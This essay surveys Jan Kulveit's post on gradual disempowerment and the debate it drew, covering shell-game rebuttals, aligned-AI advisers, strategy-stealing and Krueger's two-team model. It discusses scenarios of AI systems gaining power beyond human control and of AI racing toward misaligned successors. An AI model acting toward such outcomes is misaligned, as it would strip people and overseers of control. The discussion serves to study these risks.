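# Jan Kulveit's "Shell Games and Flinches": A Reply to Common Rebuttals of Gradual Disempowerment

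## The gradual disempowerment argument and Kulveit's post about its critics

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humans could permanently lose influence over their own society as AI replaces them bit by bit, with no sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the idea under that name in their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). Jan Kulveit, the first author, leads a research group at Charles University in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems. On 2 February 2025, he published *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post takes the argument for granted and discusses how people respond to it.

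Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe, including work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, describes AI systems rapidly seizing control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups the Kulveit paper with several others from 2025 as a new class of story about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. In these stories, no AI has to scheme or want power, and the systems may do exactly what their owners ask. A firm replaces its clerks because software is cheaper, a ministry lets a model draft its rules because the drafts are good, and a manager who refuses to adopt AI falls behind competitors who use it.

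Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the same argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July, in an eleven-page paper with a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its thesis is no weaker than the earlier version's.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims, in this order:

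1. People live among large societal systems, such as the economy and the state, which human action influences and which in turn shape the human future. At present these systems serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them serving people. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, and so have to accommodate the humans who supply these. That dependence is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
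3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both of these holds on them weaken, and what they produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans did and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the rest. Economic power buys influence over policy, for example, and favourable policy brings more economic power.
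6. If several systems drift at once, humans will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Every claim from the third onward depends on a large assumption about AI progress. The lay summary of *Position* describes machine alternatives that outcompete humans in almost all societal functions, including ordinary work, decision making, art and even companionship. Someone who expects AI progress to stall well short of that can reject the argument at this point without making any mistake about economics or politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies uninterrupted technological progress as the assumption that all the gradual accounts share.

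The claim about bad rewards requires fewer assumptions and would hold even if most people kept their jobs. If a media company already profits from making its audience angry, a better tool for finding out what angers each reader will leave readers worse off, whether or not the company has laid anyone off. Critics of the thesis tend to focus on the replacement of human workers, so much of their criticism doesn't apply to this part of the argument.

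### Two ways a society serves its members

In AI research, "alignment" usually means that an AI system does what somebody intends. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, calling an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. They call this alignment *explicit* when it comes from deliberate steering and *implicit* when it comes from the system's need for human labour and thought.

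Their example is coffee. People want it and pay for it, so growers, shippers and cafés have a reason to supply it, and nobody has to run the trade with the drinkers' welfare in mind. A drinker who switches to a brand that treats its farmers better deliberately influences the trade in a small way. The trade also needs pickers, drivers and baristas, so it has to offer them terms they will accept, and they spend their pay on things they want, including coffee.

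In the United States, labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces in a year), and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. These shares overlap because the first divides GDP by who earns it and the second by what it is spent on. People pay for much of their spending out of wages. When a machine replaces a barista, the café no longer needs her, and she also loses the wages that gave her influence over the coffee trade as a customer. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore predicts that explicit alignment will weaken along with implicit alignment, rather than make up for its loss.

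The link is weaker in politics, because a citizen without a wage still has a vote. The lay summary of *Position* warns that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens have a say. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about how rulers behave, so it is less certain than the barista's loss of income, which is close to arithmetic.

Newer data also complicate the economic picture. In *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, a series on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, labour's share is 56.8% for 2023, the lowest value since the series begins in 1950. Most of the drop since 2000 had happened by 2010, so it shouldn't be read as AI displacement already under way. Consumer spending, meanwhile, rose from around 60% of GDP between the early 1950s and the end of the 1970s to 67.9% in 2024, according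 to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*. People also live on pensions, dividends, public benefits and credit, so human demand can hold up for a while as labour's share falls. A change of a few percentage points can't show whether demand would hold up if that share fell most of the way to zero.

A commenter under Kulveit's post raised an obvious difficulty for the idea of implicit alignment by asking why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another commenter answered that the people who do take part care about those who don't. This partly supports the thesis, because if pensioners and children are safe because workers look after them, a world with no workers has lost those protectors too. But the answer also concedes that affection is part of what keeps them safe, and people may still care about each other after they lose their jobs.

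How damaging that concession is depends on how the thesis is worded. The six claims include both sources of alignment without weighing them against each other. The thesis is much stronger in the ICML lay summary, which says that the alignment of societal systems with human interests has been stable "only because" those systems needed human participation. The pensioners are a real problem for that "only", but much less of one for the more modest claim that much of the protection people enjoy comes from being needed.

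Implicit alignment might also weaken before anyone loses their job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models in practice, suggests that humans will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the work of these teams expresses different values from the work of people alone, and the teams win anyway because they are faster, then economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while people are still employed. The study offers this as a conjecture about where present patterns might lead, but if it is right, employment figures would be a poor way to detect the drift.

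### Losing a share and losing everything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment in each of the three systems they examine: the economy, culture and the state. Humans are *relatively* disempowered when they hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth and influence, though their lives may be comfortable and even improving. They are *absolutely* disempowered when they can no longer secure what they need.

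Humans can suffer a large relative loss without an absolute one. Suppose all income goes to humans today, then the economy grows a hundredfold while human income only triples. People would be three times richer on average, but humanity's share of income would have fallen from 100% to 3%. Similarly, in politics, citizens might enjoy excellent public services but have no way to change how the state provides them. This relative loss would become absolute if the state stopped protecting them.

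Many people would accept the tripled income without complaint. Anyone who calls the outcome a catastrophe therefore has to show how the first condition leads to the second, or argue that permanent loss of control is a catastrophe even in comfort. The lay summary of *Position* briefly argues that extinction or something like it could plausibly follow, because human flourishing takes up substantial resources in global terms and the loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent. The worry is that people need land, energy and clean air, and that a group with 3% of the income and no political weight would struggle to keep them against more productive competitors. That is reasonable, but the loss isn't automatic. If property rights hold, 3% of an enormous economy buys a lot of land, so much depends on whether they would hold and who would enforce them.

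Neither condition is the same as *power concentration*, in which a few humans hold nearly all power. Most people could be destitute and have no say while a dozen shareholders still controlled the world. In the outcome Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, nobody has that kind of control, including the shareholders.

### Why the three systems stand or fall together

In the paper's fifth section, Kulveit and colleagues accept that the economy, the state and culture can correct one another. If the economy stops paying people, the state can tax the machines, and if the state stops responding to the public, an angry public can replace the government. But they argue that the systems' influence on one another can do harm just as well. Companies that gain from replacing people have a reason to spend some of the gains on influencing lawmakers and public opinion, and friendlier laws or a friendlier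 public let them gain more.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also discusses the problem of shifted burdens. When people lose their earnings and the state makes up the difference, they depend more on the state's continued willingness to support them. But the state, like the economy, now needs people less than it did, both for revenue and for staff. The protections people get from the economy and the state all depend on human beings being useful, so together they are weaker than they appear.

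This shows that we can't assume the three systems are independent safeguards. How correlated their failures would be is an empirical question, and the answer might differ between, for example, a long-established democracy and a state that already depends on oil revenue. Kulveit relies on this part of the paper more than any other in his post, because he mainly criticizes people who answer a worry about one system by pointing to another.

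### The post of 2 February 2025

The post appeared three days after the paper went up on the same forum. It draws on conversations Kulveit had over the previous year and a half, so nearly all of the responses in it came from people who had heard the argument from him before they could read the published version. He leaves out people who haven't kept up with what AI can do, and focuses on thoughtful people who handle other arguments about existential risk well but, he finds, go wrong in similar ways on this one.

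In his brief summary of the thesis, Kulveit writes that to the extent that civilization serves humans, most of the reason is that humans are extremely useful to the economy and to states, and that culture evolves through human minds. He argues that once human thinking stops being useful, we should expect these systems to serve people less well. "Most of the reason" is a stronger claim than the paper's list of two sources of alignment, but more cautious than the "only because" of the later lay summary. Kulveit's summary also omits the mutual dependence of the economy, states and culture, which he relies on soon afterward.

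The rest of the post has four parts. The first covers "shell games", replies that pass the job of keeping humans in power from one institution to another. Kulveit takes the name from an earlier post by the LessWrong writer TsviBT, about plans for aligning superintelligent AI in which the hard part always seems to happen in some component other than the one under discussion. The second covers the "flinch", his word for people's attention shifting from the argument to a more familiar topic without any stated disagreement. The third, on delegating to future AI, addresses the reply that aligned AI will solve the problem later, or else we are doomed anyway. The last, on local incentives, suggests that AI companies and the safety research community have institutional reasons not to look too hard at this risk.

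Anyone can test a charge of shell games or careless delegation by checking what the reply leaves unexplained. The flinch and the incentives concern the critics' psychology and circumstances, and for these the post offers only Kulveit's recollections, with no count of the conversations. None of the four parts re-argues the thesis. Kulveit says that is not his purpose and refers readers to the paper. A reader could agree with everything he says about the critics and still think gradual disempowerment unlikely, because a false thesis can also attract bad rebuttals.

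Kulveit calls the post a subjective account and, half in jest, a rant. His co-authors have not endorsed it, although he says they sometimes noticed surprisingly similar patterns when they compared notes. He does not mean it as criticism of the people it describes. He also grants that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control does not happen first, and he considers the risk of a rapid loss unacceptably high.

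A discussion in the comments further limited the post's scope. One reader objected that Kulveit was psychoanalysing people who had merely heard a short summary and thought it wrong. The reply, in the author's voice, was that most people ignore most arguments, which needs no special explanation. The post was about particular ways of engaging with the argument that seemed somewhat specific to the sort of person who reads LessWrong, and people elsewhere engage with it differently. The post ends by comparing these patterns to cases in which money, power or a threatened ideology distorts what people are able to think about. Kulveit finds the resemblance suggestive but writes that he doesn't know "what's really going on here".

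## Relying on another institution: economy, state and culture

A shell game is a street swindle in which the ball is never under the cup the player lifts. Kulveit took the name from TsviBT's post *Shell games* (2022), which describes plans for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do essentially any intellectual work people can do. In these plans, every component looks too weak to be dangerous, yet the whole system is supposed to transform the world. Something in the system must cause that transformation, and a reader who can't find it can't tell what it would aim at.

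TsviBT illustrates this with an argument with the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine. In one medieval design, weights on a wheel sit further from the centre on the way down than on the way up, which is supposed to keep the wheel turning. A sceptic asks what moves the weights outward. The inventor replies that the turning wheel flips them over, and the sceptic points out that this uses up the wheel's energy. So the inventor slides the weights sideways instead, which takes almost no work. They would slide back, so the inventor locks them in place, but then something has to push them in again before they climb. A ramp at the bottom can do that, but it also pushes against the wheel. Each answer moves the required work to a part of the machine that the sceptic hasn't asked about yet. TsviBT calls this playing "hide the torque and hide the work".

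Kulveit also acknowledges that a shifting answer is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove an error. Different beams can carry a building's load depending on where people put the furniture, so an architect who says "it depends" when asked which beam holds the building up may be right.

A physicist can reject a perpetual motion wheel without finding its flaw, because conservation of energy rules out every such design. There is no comparable law that human influence must decline as it passes between institutions, so anyone who calls an argument about society a shell game needs some other general reason why every such arrangement would fail.

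### The argument in premises

The conversations Kulveit describes go in a circle. When he says that automation will cut people's economic power, the listener answers that the state will redistribute. When he says that a state with less need for workers and taxpayers has less reason to respond to them, the listener answers that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. When he says that culture may drift once human minds no longer produce most of it, the listener suggests an economic or political fix. Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable on its own. A commenter on the post noted that no single person has to give all of these answers. An economist may trust the state and a political scientist may trust culture, each because the other field is less familiar, so nobody takes on the problem.

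His objection has three premises:

1. Each rescue assumes that the rescuing system still serves people.
2. One cause, society's falling reliance on humans, weakens all the systems at the same time.
3. Passing the burden along puts more strain on the system that ends up carrying it.

The first is close to a definition. The second has to play the role that conservation of energy plays in ruling out a perpetual-motion wheel. For the third, Kulveit and colleagues give examples besides welfare payments. A state that shields people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they read and hear, and so over the opinions that are supposed to keep it in check. Making the state more democratic creates the opposite weakness, because the state then responds more readily to whatever voters have come to want under the influence of a drifting culture.

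An invented example shows how much the second premise matters. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with a 20% chance of failing. If they are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose there is a 15% chance of a shared cause that makes each safeguard fail 90% of the time. Each safeguard's overall failure rate is still 20% if it fails about 7.6% of the time when the cause is absent. But all three now fail together about 11% of the time, nearly fourteen times as often. A specialist who studied only one safeguard would see a 20% failure rate in both cases.

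At least one safeguard still holds 89% of the time, though, and the result depends heavily on the 15% chance assumed for the shared cause. If that chance is 1.5% instead, all three fail less than 2% of the time. So the premises imply that we shouldn't multiply the three chances as if they were independent, but not that collapse is likely.

The third premise can raise the figure even without a shared cause. If each failure doubles the chance of the next, the chances are 20%, 40% and 80%, and all three fail 6.4% of the time. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes such a sequence, in which trouble starts in culture, spreads to politics and then to economic regulation, and returns to culture as faster AI adoption. If that is right, culture is the place to defend first, which doesn't follow from Kulveit's version. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026)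 claims that attempts to regulate one system through another fail. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that such attempts can backfire, and the three premises support no more than that.

### Capital, taxes and the state behind them

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) set out rough notes on why the paper had not convinced him. Kulveit and two of his co-authors, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, joined the discussion. Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he expects them to go on owning the capital, with superhuman AI investing it for them. If AIs earn nothing, he argues, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, making more of them is so cheap that competition should push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If that fails, governments can tax AI income at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds. He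 concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects extreme inequality among humans, but not the disempowerment of all of them.

Kulveit reduced this to two defences: everyone owns index funds, and the state taxes the AIs. He answered the first by citing *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, in which Beren (2024) grants that humanity might live well as rentiers but doubts that this would happen by default in a competitive AI economy. A radical transition creates new kinds of capital, and ordinary investors may be unable to buy a fair share of it in time. Kulveit answered both defences by arguing that property and taxation work only if the state enforces them, so more depends on the state.

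Davidson asked why enforcement would matter more than it does now, since property has always depended on it. Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf, making the best point in the exchange for the shell-game charge. A worker who loses her savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. People would need enforcement no more than before, but they would have no earnings to live on when it failed.

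The point about index funds is weaker. The same participant noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Someone else replied that such rules shut out most AIs too. The rules therefore favor well-connected humans over other humans, which is the power concentration Davidson had predicted, but they don't favor AIs over humans as a group.

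### Who decides what people want

Davidson's defence of culture depends on his defence of the economy. He argues that AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but the people with money will decide what sells. He expects those who fall for addictive products to visibly do badly and lose status, and others to copy the people who flourish. He says he would worry much more about anti-human cultures if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection. Like the listeners in Kulveit's post, Davidson relies on one institution to protect another, but unlike them he says which one he is relying on.

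Kulveit objects that economists treat preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. Whoever makes most of the culture can shape demand as well as supply. He gives the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson answered that ideas that are bad for Musk have tended to reduce his influence, and that humans would own the AIs producing culture. But ownership may not help much, because people already run clickbait operations for profit, and a company whose shareholders want returns can do the same with better tools.

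Another commenter used the example of Voltaire to make a stronger defence of culture. The court of Louis XVI read him despite his hostility to it, because witty writers were scarce and those on its own side were duller. AI would end that scarcity. If groups friendly to human interests funded only 1% of the AIs that produce content, their work might still be about as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose it because they liked its message. This is a good reason to doubt that the largest producer automatically wins. But it assumes that people will continue to like the pro-human message, and Kulveit claims that culture could change that preference too.

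### Why linked systems might hold, and the endowment proposal

Late in the discussion, Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state, which start out good, wouldn't reinforce one another and stay that way. The paper's defenders underrated this question. Prosperous citizens can pay for honest newspapers and vote for governments that protect their prosperity. Links between systems amplify whatever is already happening, so the links alone give no more reason to expect decline than stability.

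Any prediction of decline must therefore come from the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, states and individuals all gain in the short run by relying on AI, which pushes every system the same way. One co-author told Davidson that the most worrying version is one in which the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible wins out. Davidson agreed that ordinary competition could produce such a shift even while people kept their money, but he thought it was better described as competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI than as an interplay of three systems. He also complained that the paper treats the incentives too abstractly for anyone to judge their strength. That complaint stands, because the push matters only if it is stronger than the forces that currently hold the systems in place.

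Davidson's most constructive suggestion, which he listed under "especially rough thoughts", was for the government to use taxes on AI to give everyone a one-time sum of money. The law would require people to invest it and let them spend only the yearly interest. Everyone would then have an income without the government having to vote for it each year. This was meant to stop the economy depending permanently on the state.

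This would be a real improvement, because a government that loses interest in its citizens can let an annual payment lapse by doing nothing, but would have to act deliberately to seize millions of investment accounts. The scheme would end the need for yearly redistribution, but every year courts would still have to uphold ownership, and officials would have to stop people from selling their shares or borrowing against them.

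The endowments could also shrink as a share of all capital. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they start at half and that capital earns 10% a year. If their holders spend all the interest while everyone else reinvests theirs, the endowments fall to about 8% of capital after 25 years and to less than 1% after 50. The holders' income would not have fallen, so the scheme could prevent absolute disempowerment, but they would have lost nearly all their share of economic power. They could slow this by spending less than the interest.

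### People who produce nothing, and people who fight back

The commenter Dagon was in effect testing the second premise by asking why modern economies support people who contribute nothing. Archimedes, who had answered that question by pointing to affection, added that societies have often used genocide or eugenics to dispose of people they regarded as a burden, even when resources weren't short. Dagon concluded that human institutions provide examples in both directions.

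Because affection doesn't depend on usefulness, the shared cause can undermine the protection it provides only indirectly, by weakening the people who care. How much this weakens the premise depends on how often the safeguards still fail under the shared cause. If each safeguard in the earlier example fails 60% of the time under that cause, rather than 90%, all three fail together about 3.4% of the time. That is less than a third of the original figure, but still four times the rate if they failed independently.

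*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, challenges the gradual scenarios on different grounds and questions whether AI progress will continue uninterrupted. These doubts don't weaken the shell-game argument, which is about what would protect people if AI did replace them, a problem that doesn't arise if progress stalls.

Jedlička comes closer with his second complaint, that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as backlash and organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now often displaces skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Such resistance would be a safeguard outside the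 three institutions, and it might start working early.

Much of this resistance also depends on people being needed, however. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it loses force as AI learns to do their jobs. Riots don't depend on anyone's usefulness, but their success depends on whether soldiers and police will suppress them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over some of that work. Jedlička concedes that failed uprisings may strengthen the existing order. Resistance is therefore most likely to help while people are still needed, so the timing of a backlash matters more than whether one occurs.

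### Secure property as an economist's assumption

The same move can happen inside a single discipline. In a February 2026 essay on post-AGI economics, Kulveit points out that most economic models assume well-defined and enforced property rights. In practice, ownership often means a row in a database that a state or company maintains, and it lasts only as long as someone with force is able and willing to defend it. A model that assumes secure property therefore also assumes that a state will keep defending human owners, which leaves the hard part of the problem to politics.

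Kulveit objects to narrow models only when people leave out considerations that could reverse the result and then present their findings as forecasts. If a model makes assumptions about ten such considerations, and each assumption has a 60% chance of being right, there is only a 0.6% chance that all ten are. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which is the mistake his shell-game argument warns against. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the model's chances are better than he suggests.

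Kulveit names two economists as examples, and both deserve more credit than the essay gives them. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper on the macroeconomics of AI estimates effects over roughly a decade, so it is an odd example to use in criticising post-AGI models. Acemoglu is also known for arguing, with James Robinson, that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to workers who could organise, which is close to Kulveit's own view.

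The other is Philip Trammell. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines fully replace labour, whoever was richest at the start will eventually own nearly everything, unless governments tax capital heavily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists the argument's assumptions, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that property claims hold indefinitely and that a functioning government can collect the tax. He writes that the conclusion is basic mathematics given those assumptions.

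But Trammell and Patel do warn against assuming that democracy would survive. They propose that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten humans far more than they threaten a state running on machines, and that such a state would treat a population able to make them as a danger to reduce. His is the stronger argument. Trammell and Patel also recognise that capital would move to countries that didn't tax it. They call this a political constraint, not a technological one, and offer only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments coordinate. They leave the hardest problem to another field, but they do so openly.

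Trammell and Ho (2026) are even more explicit about the limits of their later work. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, they classify proposals for universal redistribution and say at the outset that they are setting aside how the state would raise the revenue, so readers can see that they leave that question to others.

### How to tell a shell game from a division of labour

An engineer can check whether the beams will hold by fixing one arrangement of furniture and tracing its weight to the ground. We can test institutions in the same way by considering one stage of the scenario, such as one in which wages are close to zero, most tax revenue comes from AI companies and AI produces most of the media. We can then ask which institution protects people at that stage, what reason it has to do so other than needing their work, and whether that reason would still hold under the added burden.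 If the answer depends on a second institution, the same questions apply to that one. The defence is a shell game if it leads back to an institution that has already failed. If it stops before giving a reason, it is incomplete but may still be correct.

Unemployment insurance works well when a single factory closes. The state pays the workers from contributions that come mostly from people elsewhere who still have jobs, and voters who may need the same help punish politicians who withhold it. When almost all jobs disappear, so do the contributions, and the state needs a new source of money and a new reason to keep paying.

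"The state will redistribute" fails as it stands, because it gives no reason why the state would keep serving people it no longer needs. Davidson's endowment argument goes further, but it depends on courts continuing to defend those people's property. His wider argument depends on the leaders of a few governments and AI companies, who he expects will keep control of their own AI. That argument isn't a shell game, because it doesn't shift the problem to yet another institution, but on his account it might protect only a few dozen people.

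## Relying on future aligned AI

Some of the alignment researchers Kulveit talked to gave an answer that didn't address the economy, the state or culture. They said gradual disempowerment isn't a top problem to worry about now, because either future aligned AI will solve it or we are doomed anyway. On this view, aligned AI systems far cleverer than people can work out how to keep people in power, while misaligned ones will ruin us by some faster route.

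Like a shell game, this answer leaves the hard part to something else, but Kulveit discusses it separately and takes it more seriously. He considers the sarcastic retort that humans would then stay in control by doing exactly what the AIs tell them, but sets it aside as a strawman. Keeping people in power may be "just another problem, solvable by better cognition". No law rules this out the way conservation of energy rules out a perpetual-motion machine, so a smarter AI might find a solution.

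### Whose AI it would be

Kulveit's reply starts by asking how anyone came to have a superhuman AI aligned to them. The smarter an AI is, he argues, the more likely it is that a powerful company or a government made it, so he doesn't expect it to be a faithful representative running in someone's garage. The makers' circumstances shape what the AI is for, so we have to ask who its *principal* is, meaning the person or body whose wishes its makers want it to serve.

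He then argues that by the time superintelligent AI exists, weaker AI will have spread through the institutions that build it, made people less relevant to them and changed their incentives. For example, if a finance ministry has let AI draft its rules for ten years and gets most of its revenue from AI companies, a superintelligent adviser it commissions will serve the ministry as it is by then. Anyone who pictures the principal as "you, personally" is assuming that individuals have already taken back much of the power that bureaucracies, states and corporations hold today.

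The researchers' dilemma therefore leaves out the case where the AI works as its makers intended and most or all people still lose power. How likely this is depends partly on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it arrives within a year or two of the first AI able to run a ministry, weaker AI will have had little time to change the institutions that build superintelligence. Kulveit concedes that AI capabilities could jump this quickly. But he thinks today's institutions are already much less aligned to humans than they seem, so a fast arrival wouldn't remove his worry about whom the AI serves.

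### Greenblatt's case for aligned advisers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the fullest case for trusting aligned AI in comments on the LessWrong announcement of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He acknowledged that he hadn't read the paper in detail, but one of its authors thanked him for raising an obvious objection that it had not directly addressed.

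He claims that if engineers solve *single-single alignment*, so that one AI system reliably does what one person or principal intends, and if this adds little to the cost of AI, people will ask their AIs what would happen under various ways of running a company or a country. If the AI answers that one of these ways would leave all humans powerless, they will choose another.

Greenblatt also expects people who run organisations to be too savvy to give up their own power by handing control to an AI that serves some abstract mission. Shareholders don't want to end up dead or powerless either, so they will want the company's AI to be honest with them, and they can vote for a change if it reports trouble. If a few organisations go astray anyway, everyone else can sue them, and any that escape will take only part of the world's resources. He thinks selfishness is enough to make all this happen,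 even if people don't cooperate.

The case also uses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy that rivals use to gain influence, and so keep their share. If a rival's AI grows rich by building robot factories, yours can build them too. Christiano recognised that this works less well when the two sides want different things. Suppose unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the future, while humans have 99% and spend only a tenth of that. The AI then supplies 1 part in 10.9 of the effort, so it might get about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, after which people can keep what remains.

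Greenblatt claims only that some humans would stay in charge, and he doesn't present this as reassuring for the typical person. He thinks humans could use AI to seize power from other humans, and he finds it plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during the transition. He also argues that the humans in charge could keep everyone else alive cheaply, since feeding all of humanity costs around 1% of world GDP even now.

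In May 2025 Greenblatt developed the idea of advisers into a proposal, *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*. He argues that most of the concern would go away if every person had a competitive, aligned AI representative before losing power. He wants AI companies to be required to let outsiders retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the most loyal version. He gives low priority to studying how whole civilisations stay aligned, partly because the representatives could do that research later. This is a careful version of the delegation Kulveit describes. But Greenblatt admits that good advisers might not arrive until much of the disempowerment has happened, which is Kulveit's point about timing.

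Commenters on the proposal doubted that the representatives would be evenly matched. One imagined being represented by GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much stronger model, and expected the government to talk GPT-4 into anything. Another argued that AI advisers would come either too early or too late to help. While AI is too weak to replace workers, a busy person with an adviser faces corporate lawyers who have the same tools and more skill. Once AI is good enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, it can also do her job, and she has nothing to bargain with. Someone replied that the powerful are not a single bloc, and that some would defend the scheme against the others. These are serious objections to the hope that representatives would protect most people, but they count much less against Greenblatt's narrower claim that somebody would keep power.

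### Leaders who serve their institutions

Kulveit disputed the narrower claim, arguing that even today individuals have less control than Greenblatt assumes. A prime minister or chief executive pursues some personal aims and tries not to harm citizens or shareholders too blatantly, but also does whatever keeps the state powerful or the company growing. The leader "serves the local god" in return for power, money and status, mostly without being aware of it. Kulveit also doubted that anyone is currently making a serious attempt to align AI to individual users.

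Kulveit imagined how a well-behaved AI might answer a user who asked the right question. It would politely confirm that the user is on a path to disempowerment and would need to reform the government massively to get off it. But it would decline to advise on how to do that, because such advice would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching. It would offer mental health advice instead.

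David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, made the same point more soberly in a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours (recorded in August 2025, published in January 2026). He called aligned advisers the biggest reason for hope, but doubted that a government would let citizens have AI that could organise really effective protests against it. He said officials might get AI that does whatever they say, while everyone else gets a "hobbled" civilian version.

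Kulveit's description of leaders doesn't quite answer Greenblatt, because a constrained leader can still be powerful. A chief executive who can't resist the pressure to grow still collects a salary, and shareholders still collect dividends. Greenblatt assumes only that these people will notice a threat to their own position and act on it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who joined the thread, gave a reason to think they might not. His "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences won't create it. One example in the discussion was American officials early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the rules stopped many laboratories from testing for the virus. If each official had had an aligned AI, half might have asked it how to allow testing, and the other half how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment. Testing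 might well have remained illegal, even though every AI had done what its user wanted.

Greenblatt's side tends to treat a terrible outcome as proof that the AI wasn't aligned. Byrnes thinks this doesn't follow, because people want incompatible things. Someone may want to avoid making trouble today and also want to be alive in thirty years, and an AI that acts on the first wish has still served its user. Developers could train AI to favour the wishes people would endorse on reflection, but then the wisdom would come from the developers and the AI would be steering its user, which fits poorly with a plan to keep users in control. Byrnes argued both sides and didn't settle on either.

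Another commenter replied that foolish users don't doom everyone. If only 1% of people listen to good advice, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but that 1% would keep their share. This is a good answer where each person can act alone, as in investing, but not where a solution needs nearly everyone to take part. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty against reckless AI development and the other half refuse, the AI race continues.

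### Krueger's two teams

David Krueger, also an author of the paper, illustrated the competitive pressure with a simple model of two teams of humans and AIs, A and B. Both teams start with their humans in charge. The humans in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that A will survive but its humans will no longer be in charge.

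The logic is that of optimising under a constraint. Let X be the set of all plans, S the smaller set of plans that keep the humans in charge, and P(x) the power that plan x brings. Then

max P(x) over S ≤ max P(x) over X.

B can match A only if one of the most powerful plans happens to keep humans in charge. Otherwise B falls behind, and because the stronger team takes everything, even a tiny gap leaves B with nothing.

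Greenblatt questioned the rule that only one team survives, then changed the model so that his argument wouldn't depend on it. His teams are two AI companies, A and B. A wants power only for the AI systems descended from its own. B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible in expectation, which is easier than guaranteeing that control. B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3 months.

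If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does, while using a tiny fraction of the resources to keep its humans alive and letting them decide how the resources are finally used. B therefore wins almost 50% of the time, even if the winner takes all.

If alignment isn't solved, B stops for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. B can afford the month only if it leads by more than one month, which covers 2 of the 6 months in the range. Its chance of winning with humans in control is

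2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

That is a third of the original 50%. A wins the race in two thirds of cases, and in the remaining sixth B wins with an AI it has failed to align. Greenblatt accepts that this would be terrible, but he would call it an alignment failure, not gradual disempowerment.

He also identified the crux of his disagreement with Krueger. He thinks a one-time sacrifice may be enough to stay in control, while Krueger expects the sacrifice to be perpetual. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a human-controlled company starts out the same size as a rival. If it loses 10% of its resources once and then grows as fast as the rival, it stays at 90% of the rival's size. If it instead falls 2% further behind every month, it will be at about 9% of the rival's size after ten years.

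Krueger expects a perpetual cost because he thinks checking an AI will remain expensive even if the AI is aligned, and people who ship without checking will get ahead of those who check. He also imagines an obedient AI offering to build a successor that would beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Many people would accept. If people accepted the same offer in each generation and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would fall below one half after seven generations (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

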